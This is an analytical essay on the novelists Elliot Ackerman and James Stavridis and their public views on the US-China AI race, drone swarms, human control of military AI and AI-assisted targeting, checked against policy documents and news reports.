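# Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis on AI risk and the US-China AI race: their interviews and essays

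## The authors, their three novels, and how to tell their views from the plots

Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis are American authors and combat veterans who have written three novels together about twenty-first-century wars: *2034* (2021), *2054* (2024) and *2084* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main theme of the second book, and in the third an AI plans one side's war. While promoting the novels, they also gave their opinions on the real race between the United States and China to build AI, AI's effect on war, and what governments should do about it. They have an audience in the armed forces, and the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict called the trilogy the "gold standard of the genre" in *Imagine and Adapt* (2026).

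Quoting them takes some care, because both men tend to move from a plot to the real world and back within a single answer.

### Two careers

Ackerman spent eight years in the Marine Corps, with stints in special operations and with the CIA's Special Activities Division, according to Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen* transcript. He served five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, fought in the Second Battle of Fallujah and left as a captain. Penguin Random House's *2084* page lists the Silver Star and the Purple Heart among his decorations. He has written novels and memoirs, and he contributes to *The Atlantic*. He told Bergen that he navigated western Iraq with a compass and a clipboard of map sheets, and that the Marines came to depend on networks during his service.

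Stavridis spent 37 years in the US Navy. He commanded a destroyer squadron and a carrier strike group, ran the Navy's innovation think tank Deep Blue after the September 11 attacks, and served his last four years as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander. He retired in 2013 and then spent five years as dean of the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. As of August 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Adm. James Stavridis, USN, Ret* listed him as chair of the foundation's board since June 2021 and as partner and vice chairman of the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm. He joined Carlyle in 2018, according to Carlyle's *James Stavridis*. He also writes a column for Bloomberg Opinion, analyses international security for NBC News, and writes novels on his own. In November, Reynolds (2026) reviewed the newest, *The Turning Tide*, in *Stavridis Sails Into Wouk Territory*.

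Neither man has a background in building AI, but Stavridis still advises the government. He told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that he holds the highest level of security clearance and that the hardest part of writing fiction was staying within the limits of classified material. So when he is vague about a military system, a reader can't tell whether he is being discreet or doesn't know.

The two men knew each other through Fletcher, where Ackerman had studied and Stavridis, as dean, made him writer in residence. The trilogy was Stavridis's idea. He told Intercontinental Exchange's podcast, which interviewed both men in early 2024, that he supplies the big picture and an outline, and Ackerman writes the first draft. They then pass each chapter back and forth until both are satisfied, so readers can't safely treat a sentence in the novels as either man's opinion.

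### The three novels

*2034* begins with a clash in the South China Sea that neither government intended to become a world war. The decisive technology is cyber attack. In the chapter "Blinding the Elephant", the Americans lose the sensors and communications their forces depend on, and Russian ships attack the undersea cables that carry the internet. The fighting escalates to nuclear war. China destroys San Diego and Galveston, and the United States destroys Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to the Kirkus review of the sequel, *2054*. Neither country wins, and India comes out ahead.

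*2054*, which Penguin Press published on 12 March 2024, opens with the collapse of President Ángel Castro, a popular leader who has served three terms and wants a fourth. His staff digitally alter images to hide how badly he fell. He dies, and the suspected weapon is remote gene editing, which in the story can damage the heart by interfering with the way the body renews its cells. Two political camps, the Dreamers and the Truthers, believe different accounts of the death and bring the country to the edge of civil war. Meanwhile, several nations are racing towards the singularity, by which Ackerman and Stavridis mostly mean the merging of human biology with technology. The real futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave them the idea, appears as a character. Kirkus Reviews (2024) thought the threat from the singularity was the novel's weak point, saying it "doesn't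 come through convincingly", and found the stakes vaguer than in the first book.

*2084* followed on 12 May 2026. In the novel, climate change has made the equator barely habitable, and Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil lead an alliance, the Reparationists, that claims land from the richer north. The United States and China, now allies, oppose them as the Consortium. AI has a larger military role here than in the other two novels. A system called Beginner's Mind, which operates from India, draws up the Reparationists' strategic, operational and tactical plans. In *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, the former CIA officer Joe Zacks writes that people still decide the battle. The Indonesian commander, Joko, changes a feint the system had planned because he better understands how the enemy will interpret it, and a tip from a human spy sets off events the system could not predict. The outcome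 is a comforting one for two veterans to write, but because Ackerman and Stavridis chose it, it is not evidence that human judgement will keep its edge over military AI.

### Warning without predicting

Stavridis calls this cautionary fiction, meaning stories that show a disaster so that people will avoid it, without claiming it will happen. He set out the idea most fully in Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), where he traced it to the Cold War. His models include Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them; Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964); and *The Third World War* (1978) by Sir John Hackett, a retired British general who, like Stavridis, had held a NATO command. Stavridis told Bergen he thought literature had helped the superpowers avoid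 such a war. Ackerman agreed and suggested why. He said Washington and Moscow could agree on almost nothing, but both had made the effort to imagine a nuclear war, so neither wanted one. He thinks nobody has yet imagined the dangers in the trilogy as fully.

The two men offered this attractive theory without an example of a novel that changed a decision, and fear of retaliation would explain the same peace without fiction. The works they took as models also suggest different remedies. *Dr. Strangelove* makes nuclear strategy look insane, while Hackett wanted NATO to spend more on conventional forces. A reader frightened by a story about AI could likewise conclude that the world should slow down or that America should hurry up and win. The novels can't settle which, so one has to look at what the authors say outside them.

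When Stavridis explains why he writes novels, he usually begins with the size of the audience. He told the Carnegie Council that a good policy book might find a thousand readers, while *2034* had found 300,000 or 400,000. Bergen pointed out that one of Stavridis's own lectures on security had drawn more than 700,000 viewers, so fiction was not his only way to reach a large audience. Stavridis also says that readers think harder about an idea when a character carries it, and that fiction frees him from the "straitjacket" of footnotes. Ackerman says that people forget what you tell them but remember how you made them feel, and editorials seldom move people. Without footnotes, though, readers can't check the reasoning behind a plot.

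A more serious objection is that a warning is very hard to prove wrong when its authors say it isn't a prediction. They can claim foresight if the disaster comes, or say that people may have listened if it doesn't. Ackerman and Stavridis also don't keep strictly to this disclaimer. At the Carnegie Council, Ackerman said the trilogy was about the three great challenges "we predict" for the century, moments before Stavridis explained that the books were not predictive. Ackerman also said there that the arrival of ChatGPT had left them feeling a little vindicated, as if they had made a forecast. By May 2026 he was more careful, and told NPR, in KMUW's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning*, that they speculate about worst cases and do not try to predict.

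Publishers Weekly asked Stavridis how he keeps reality from overtaking the books, given that *2034* mentions a one-term Pence presidency. Borrowing a distinction from military planning, he said that the strategic themes have to hold up, but that readers will forgive errors lower down and the tactical details are bound to be "very hit or miss". The themes he named were tension between the United States and China, the rise of India, and the place of AI and biotechnology in that contest. His answer concedes that something in the books can be tested, but it is hard to imagine a plausible century that would refute these themes. Even the theme of US-China tension is loose enough that *2084* can make the two countries allies. The two men's specific claims about the present are much easier to check, and most of them are in the interviews.

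### Whose words are they?

A statement counts as Ackerman's or Stavridis's own view when he makes it himself, about the real world, not to explain a character or a plot. Words from an interviewer, a publisher or an episode summary don't count, even if neither man objects to them.

In KALW's *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing*, an NPR interview from March 2024, the host Mary Louise Kelly described B.T., a scientist in *2054*, as hopeful about the technology and convinced that humans will always have the edge. Ackerman explained why B.T. is optimistic but did not say that he shared the view. In other answers he calls himself an optimist about Americans and the human species, which is different from believing that people will always outdo machines. NPR replayed part of his answer about B.T. in May 2026, leaving out B.T. and keeping only the gloomy half, about forces of change pushing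 the country towards civil war. Kelly correctly introduced the clip as a description of the plot, but a listener who heard the clip without her introduction could easily take it for Ackerman's forecast.

Readers can mistake an interviewer's words for Ackerman's or Stavridis's views. In his podcast's narration, Bergen defined the singularity as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence and its growth accelerates "beyond any hope of human control". Stavridis had just defined it differently, as a merger of biology, engineering and computing. In Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near*, the interviewer asked about technological growth that is "out of control and irreversible", and Ackerman replied by praising Kurzweil's foresight, without taking up the phrase. Crediting these lines to Ackerman and Stavridis would make it seem that they warned in 2024 of machines that nobody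 can stop. Stavridis's own statement that spring was milder. He said that AI is here, that it could be quite dangerous, and that people have to steer it.

The third case looks like a transcription error. Near the end of the Carnegie Council event, an audience member asked Ackerman, by name, about ChatGPT and his writing. After a joke from Ackerman, the transcript shows Stavridis answering that the two began the book before ChatGPT became famous and that they don't use it. The answer continues under Ackerman's name, and Stavridis then calls it "the right answer". Stavridis is unlikely to have been praising his own answer, so the whole reply is probably Ackerman's. The attribution matters little here because the speaker says "we" throughout, but the apparent error is a reason to treat speaker labels as evidence rather than proof. Audible warns that its transcripts may also contain errors.

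No rule can sort every remark into plot or personal view. When Ackerman was asked why governments matter so much in *2054*, he began with the plot and ended by calling the contest to dominate AI a "zero-sum game", as if that were true in general. The remark is weak evidence of his own view unless he repeats it when he isn't being asked about the book.

### The main interviews and essays, by date

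- 31 March 2021: both men on *2034*, at Carnegie Council's *2034* (2021) event.
- Undated, on *2034*: both men with Alexander Vindman for Lawfare; Stavridis alone with Ian Bremmer for GZERO Media.
- Early 2024: both men, Intercontinental Exchange podcast.
- March 2024: Ackerman alone, on the radio programme of Defense One (2024); Stavridis alone, in Publishers Weekly; both men, on NPR.
- March 2024: both men, as joint authors of an essay on drone swarms in *The Wall Street Journal*.
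- 12 March 2024: both men, in Tufts Now.
- 19 March 2024: both men, at the Carnegie Council.
- 21 March 2024: both men, in Military.com's *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* and on the podcast The Realignment.
- April 2024: Stavridis alone, in the Institute for Global Affairs' *Anchored Insight* (2024).
- 5 April 2024: Ackerman alone, for Intelligence Squared, in Metacast's *A Journey Into Our Geopolitical Future, with Elliot Ackerman* (2024).
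- 21 May 2024: both men, with Peter Bergen; the date is from New America's *The Man Who Led NATO Is Trying to Frighten You* (2024).
- 12 and 13 May 2026: both men, on NPR's *All Things Considered* and then at greater length on its podcast *Sources & Methods*, in WKNO's *2084* (2026).
- 2026: Stavridis alone, in the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Admiral Stavridis on NATO and the World of 2084*.
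- 2026: both men, in The Chuck ToddCast's *Interview Only w/ Elliot Ackerman & James Stavridis* and on the *State Secrets* podcast, in The Cipher Brief's *2084*.

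## The US-China race for AI: winning it and working with China

Stavridis said in 2024 that the United States has to win the race for AI, and in 2026 that it should work with China to control the technology. Both statements fit the view he held as early as 2021, when he wanted the United States to compete and cooperate with China. Ackerman's argument about the race is more sweeping and leaves much less room for cooperation.

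### What Stavridis has said since 2021

In 2021 Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, interviewed Stavridis about *2034*. Stavridis said that the United States had a "slight edge" over China in offensive cyber technology, AI, machine learning and quantum computing, but that the edge was shrinking fast. He saw a strong possibility that China would be ahead in all of these fields within 10 to 15 years. Gardels asked how America could keep up, and whether the two countries could negotiate curbs or a code of conduct on AI and other advanced weapons. Stavridis answered the first question at length, recommending measures that included better science teaching, more government money for research, incentives for companies to work with the military, and partnerships with allies. On negotiation, he said only that countries should build a system of deterrence for cyber attacks like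 the one for nuclear weapons. Later in the interview, though, he said that America should confront China where it must and cooperate wherever it can, including on arms control.

He was blunter with Bergen in 2024. He compared the contest to the race for the atomic bomb, told listeners to watch the film *Oppenheimer* again, and said that America has to win for its national security. He said America still led but China was catching up because it was "throwing many more resources at the problem", though he gave no figures.

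The 2026 remark comes from *Good Citizen*, the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's podcast. The host asked which present-day choices mattered most, and Stavridis went through the novels' subjects in order. On China, he said that the United States must convince China not to attack Taiwan or claim the whole South China Sea, that China must get the United States to stay out of its internal affairs, and that the two need "paths of communication". On AI, he said that people have to get control of AI agents and that working with China on controlling AI would be "a really good idea".

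This adds to Stavridis's 2024 position. He took back nothing he had said about winning, and a person can want America to have the best AI while also wanting both countries to keep theirs under control. He now names AI itself as something to cooperate on, which he had not done in the *Noema* interview. But he gave it only one sentence, and the host moved on to the brutality of war without asking what he would do if these two goals conflicted because controlling AI meant slowing down American companies.

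His other 2026 interviews don't clearly settle it. According to the show notes for The Chuck ToddCast, both men called Trump's recent summit with Xi Jinping a huge win for China and terrible for Taiwan. The wording is the podcast's, but it suggests that Stavridis can favour talking to Beijing and still dislike what a particular president gets from the talks.

### The atomic bomb and the quantum computer

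The comparison with the bomb captures the fear that a rival will get there first, but it fits less well in other ways. The race to build the bomb ended with a successful test, and AI has no equivalent moment. The American monopoly also lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies. The two countries later negotiated limits on their arsenals. *Oppenheimer* is an odd film to recommend to someone who should want to win a race, since its hero wins and then worries about the arms race he helped start. The comparison supports Stavridis's 2026 remark at least as well as his 2024 one.

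Stavridis also told Bergen he worried that America would lose the AI race at almost the same time as quantum computers arrived. He said cyber security would then offer no security, and American systems would be "completely vulnerable". He didn't explain how, but one plausible explanation is that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that has long protected most internet traffic, while AI could find flaws in software faster than defenders could fix them. Even without dominating the world, an enemy could exploit a period in which it could read American communications and shut down American networks.

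This fear is more modest and better defined than Ackerman's. But a country can also protect itself by adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers, whether it is first or second in AI. Stavridis's advice for surviving a cyber attack doesn't depend on winning the race either. He told Bergen that the military should harden its sensors, lay secret backup cables, and hold an annual exercise in which forces practise war without GPS.

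### Ackerman's zero-sum argument

Ackerman made his case in two interviews about *2054*, with the Carnegie Council and with Fox News. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Technologies such as AI and quantum computing can make a country's knowledge grow exponentially, with vast gains in a short time.
2. The first country to reach that kind of growth will outpace its rivals so far that it can dominate them.
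3. Technological power could therefore become the real source of national power, ahead of military or economic power.
4. The contest is zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is another's loss.
5. So it belongs to great-power politics, and governments drive it by backing the technologies they think are worth betting on.

It is hard to say how much of this Ackerman believes about the real world. He told Fox News that he was thinking particularly of the technology "that we're imagining", and in both interviews the prize is the novel's singularity. He does seem to find the logic convincing, and he isn't alone. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan (2026) recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

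The second step is the weakest, because exponential growth doesn't by itself produce a runaway winner. Suppose that AI in two countries doubles in capability every year, and that one country is six months ahead. The leader will stay six months ahead and about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every three months instead, the same lead makes the leader four times as capable, so a short lead matters more when progress is fast. But for the follower to fall further behind, the leader has to improve faster *because* it is ahead, perhaps by using its AI to build better AI, and it has to stop others from copying the results. Ackerman didn't argue for either condition.

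The fourth step wrongly equates a country's rank with its welfare. Only one country can be first, but both can end up better off, or both can be ruined, as they are in *2034*.

### How long does a lead last?

The evidence on copying goes against Ackerman. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) cites Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent by the 2026 edition. The gap is measured on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Those votes are a poor measure of which model would find more security flaws in an enemy's network, so the military gap could be wider. By December 2026, the best openly released Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones, and American companies had better models they had not released.

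Elbaum thinks a major cause of the shrinking US lead is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only the teacher's answers, so they don't have to steal it or see inside it. His example is a model that Stanford researchers trained in 2023 for $600, compared with $82,000 for Meta's Llama. That comparison overstates the savings, because the Stanford team started from Llama and the $600 paid only for the last stage. But distillation is still cheap, and if Elbaum is right about its importance, Stavridis correctly foresaw the shrinking lead but missed that China would catch up partly by spending less.

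Distillation requires an existing model to copy, however, so a country that only copies will stay behind, and American companies can slow the copying by withholding their best models. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside those companies and to get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a while before their public release. He also points out that even with the best model, the armed forces still have to test it and fit it into their work.

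Chips are a stronger barrier than secrecy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the administration's export controls, so he had a reason to make them sound effective. In the same interview he complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, which, if true, means a country in second place can still do plenty of harm.

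America's lead is therefore worth having, but on this evidence it is only months in models and perhaps years in chips, far from the permanent dominance Ackerman described. His best reply would be that a few months could be enough if AI began to speed up its own development sharply. That is possible, but the argument would then depend on a forecast about AI research that neither he nor Stavridis made in these interviews.

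### War by miscalculation

Stavridis doesn't think either country will set out to start a war for global dominance before 2034. He worries most about miscalculation, which he explained to Gardels as misjudging how far a fight will escalate and failing to understand what the other side wants. His model is 1914, when an assassination in a corner of the Austro-Hungarian Empire led to a war that had destroyed four empires by 1918. A modern version might start in the South China Sea, with an American destroyer, a Chinese military aircraft and a Chinese merchant ship.

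Bergen brought up the closest real case. In 2001 two Chinese fighters intercepted a US Navy spy plane over the South China Sea, and one collided with it on its third close pass. The pilot of that fighter was lost. The American plane, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held the crew until diplomats settled the dispute. Stavridis agreed that the incident could have gone "very differently and very dangerously".

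He used to think a deliberate attack was more likely. In 2021 he agreed that Xi was intent on taking Taiwan by force, and he told Gardels that people should listen to Admiral Philip Davidson, the former US commander in the region, who thought China might move within six years. By 2024 he was calling an invasion unlikely "for a variety of reasons", which he didn't list. He also told Bergen that a serious economic reversal would make China more dangerous, because autocrats look for enemies abroad when people are unhappy at home. A war that began that way would be at least partly deliberate.

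Racing for AI could make an accidental war more likely. The 2001 collision shows that the two countries can get into a crisis without a race, but 1914 has more to do with racing than Stavridis mentioned. Some German leaders were willing to risk war that summer because they expected Russia's rearmament to make it too strong to fight a few years later. A government that believed Ackerman's second step, that the first country to get there will dominate everyone else, would face the same temptation even if the belief were false, because it would think its last chance to act was before a rival got there.

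Stavridis might answer that falling behind is riskier. In 2021 he advised arming Taiwan until it was like a porcupine, too hard for China to digest. That is a sound argument about deterring an invasion, but arming Taiwan does little about a pilot who flies too close. To handle that kind of incident, the two governments need ways to find out quickly what happened and what the other side intends.

### Racing and talking in 2026

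They began to build some that year. When Trump visited Beijing in May, neither government's official summary mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and the leaders discussed AI only lightly. Pressure for more grew before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) called for putting the threat from the most advanced AI at the top of the agenda. The weekend before the summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking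 before an emergency arises.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The US government announced both late on 25 September in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, and the White House said that China had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese government used the name "AI Dialogue" in its nearly identical text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one. Because the two governments' accounts differ even on the name, it is wise to compare them on more important points.

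Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the agreement's channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and doesn't restrain either country's AI, so she considers it a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. This is close to what Stavridis meant by paths of communication. The two countries can easily keep racing under the agreement because it doesn't require either to slow down. Washington and Moscow similarly kept building warheads after they set up a hotline in 1963.

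A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

By November the two governments were discussing more cooperation. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would require more of both sides than a phone line, since a good test can reveal what a country's models can do. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

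Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement about military operations. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how such a rule would work more than a week after the meeting.

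So the two countries can race and talk in the same week, at least while the talks require little of either. Controlling AI, as Stavridis asked, would probably require more, perhaps limits on what companies build or how fast they release it. Trump has shown little interest in such limits. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he warned again that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

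## AI in military decisions: faster choices and the human in the loop

Ackerman and Stavridis mostly emphasize speed when they describe the military advantage of leading in AI. In *Drone Swarms Are About to Change the Balance of Military Power*, a March 2024 essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, they argued that AI would soon direct drones in swarms, with software coordinating many drones as one force without a pilot for each. They expect swarms to beat defenders who decide at human speed. Stavridis has also argued that AI would help commanders make better decisions and kill fewer civilians. Speed is harder to combine with those benefits than he suggests, because checking a machine's advice takes time.

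### What 650,000 drones would buy

The essay begins with an Iranian-designed Shahed drone, costing about $20,000, that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024. Three days later, Ukrainian sea drones sank a $70 million Russian warship. Ackerman and Stavridis then turn to the USS *Gerald R. Ford*, a $13 billion aircraft carrier. The same money would buy 650,000 Shaheds, and they write that a few hits could cripple the ship and perhaps sink it, though they concede that its defences would very probably stop a few dozen drones.

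The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out most of what an attack would require. The attacker also needs launch sites, crews and fresh information about the ship's location, since a carrier can move more than 500 miles in a day and a basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates. Each Shahed also works only once, while a carrier can launch aircraft for about 50 years. Carriers are also very hard to sink. In 2005 the US Navy set off explosives in and around a retired one, the *America*, for about four weeks before sinking it. A few hits on the flight deck could still put a carrier out of action, so "cripple" is much more plausible than "sink".

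Comparing the drone's price with that of the missile that shoots it down would support the essay's conclusion better than the price of the *Ford* does. American destroyers have fired missiles costing roughly $2 million each at Houthi drones. A hundred Shaheds cost about as much as one of those missiles, and a destroyer has fewer than a hundred launch cells. Ships also have guns and jammers, but by these figures an attacker could use up a ship's missiles for very little money.

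Stavridis's practical advice is more moderate than the essay's tone. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In *The US Military Is Getting Smaller, Cheaper and Smarter*, Stavridis welcomed the plan but compared the change to turning a dimmer, and said money should move gradually from small numbers of old systems to large numbers of new ones. He would keep some traditional ships and aircraft alongside the autonomous systems.

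### Deciding faster than the enemy

Ackerman and Stavridis base their argument that swarms would win on the ideas of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, in which the faster side gains the advantage. The essay says that American forces had faced more than 150 drone attacks since October 2023 and had defeated all but one. Each time, people saw the drone, recognised it as a threat, decided to respond and fired. Ackerman and Stavridis argue that a swarm would contain too many drones for people to respond in this way, and that only AI could direct so many at once. They therefore expect a contest of "swarm versus swarm", won by the side with the faster software.

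The defenders' record was a little worse than that. Of these attacks, only the one in Jordan had killed American troops, but others got through. On Christmas Day 2023, for example, a drone wounded three US service members at Erbil in Iraq, one of them critically. This correction helps the argument, because if single drones could get past human defenders, a swarm should get through more easily.

A bigger problem is that the essay assumes people run the defence by hand. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have used such weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on ships. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks the targets and fires. Navies can therefore already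 respond to one kind of attack at machine speed. But an automatic gun can still run out of ammunition, and in a swarm attack that may be a bigger danger than a slow OODA loop.

Speed also helps only a side that has understood what it sees. If a crew mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy in the second step, a faster loop will lead it to the wrong decision sooner.

### What American policy requires

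Near the end of the essay, Ackerman and Stavridis say that the United States has insisted on keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each lethal strike before an AI-based system carries it out. They ask whether America's adversaries will show similar restraint or remove the human to gain an edge.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including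 supervised systems that fire at equipment to defend ships and bases against "saturation attacks", a case very close to the essay's scenario.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the directive's 2023 update kept the phrase about human judgement unchanged.

Horowitz adds that the directive deals with developing and fielding weapons. The law of war and separate Pentagon rules govern their use and make people responsible for it, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. But a commander who launches a weapon that will find its own target an hour later is accountable for its use without being in the loop in the essay's sense.

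Congress has been trying to define "appropriate." In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would allow the military to let a machine choose targets under supervision, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

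The essay greatly overstates the contrast between a restrained America and unrestrained enemies. Jamming creates pressure to remove the human, as do authoritarian governments and the need for speed. Russian jamming kept cutting the links between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, and Horowitz says that some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last kilometre alone and strike a target of a permitted type. Any army that faces heavy jamming has the same reason to build such weapons. Countries may differ more in how carefully they test them than in whether they build them.

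Ackerman sounded less certain about the policy when he spoke to Fox News about *2054*. He said that AI would change war "from targeting to command and control", and asked whether a human would always make the decision to use lethal force or whether militaries would sometimes delegate it to algorithms to respond faster. He called these big questions but didn't answer them. The same article quotes Stavridis, from another interview, on the challenge of balancing machine autonomy with human oversight, which is closer to the directive than the essay's "always".

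Part of this question became a legal fight in 2026 because Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did not want the Pentagon to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, reported that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating it a supply-chain risk. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was right that language models aren't ready for such weapons, but that the quarrel was needless because, as far as he knows, the Pentagon wasn't asking for them. After an appeals court sided with the government, 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit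 to reconsider decision*. A news search turned up no comment from Stavridis on the dispute. Ackerman's questions to Fox News were about whether a human or an algorithm decides, and the case also raises the question of how much say the algorithm's maker should have.

### Would AI advice prevent mistakes?

Stavridis made his case for AI as an adviser in a 2023 Bloomberg column, *Ukraine War May Become a Proving Ground for AI*. His main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 civilians, because an officer mistook it for a hostile military jet. Stavridis wrote that an AI adviser could have compared the radar picture with vast numbers of similar cases and "almost certainly" would have recognised a civilian aircraft. He also cited the 2011 air campaign in Libya, which he commanded. NATO struggled to avoid killing civilians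 and to choose the best targets, and he thinks AI could easily have helped with both.

The *Vincennes* is a good example for him in one way, because telling an airliner from a fighter is a narrow task with plenty of data to train and test a system on, and people still make this kind of mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

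But the Navy's investigation found that in 1988 the ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Under stress, the crew had misread the information in front of them. An AI adviser might have corrected them by stating a plain conclusion, or they might have misread that too.

The opposite failure happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew believed it and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. A good AI adviser would have to be right more often than the crew, and the crew would have to know when to overrule it.

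Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes automation bias as over-relying on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that, because of this bias, simply putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She does not conclude that people should always have more control. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely than they can. She recommends testing, training and clear procedures, which militaries are fairly good at.

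Horowitz worries that the training may not reach senior commanders. Crews practise with their weapons under strict procedures, but a commander who reads recommendations off an AI dashboard may know little about how it produces them. The adviser that Stavridis wanted in Libya would have advised a commander at that senior level.

A case CNN reported in September 2026 looks much like what Kahn and Horowitz fear. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that in the spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about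 intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

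One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but the account relies on four anonymous people, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic quarrel. Something similar happened without AI in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US ships shadowed it for weeks and inspectors found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired. Still, AI advice helped cause the episode CNN reported, which is the sort of incident at sea that Stavridis fears could start a war by miscalculation.

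Humans were in the loop throughout. The analyst trusted the machine and others trusted the analyst, but the officials who finally checked had time to do so. The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes, and a crew facing a swarm might have seconds. The delay that prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship would count as a weakness under the essay's OODA argument. Militaries have time for such a delay when they are deciding whether to stop a freighter, but mostly don't when a missile is on its way, so they need to prove a defensive system's reliability before the battle.

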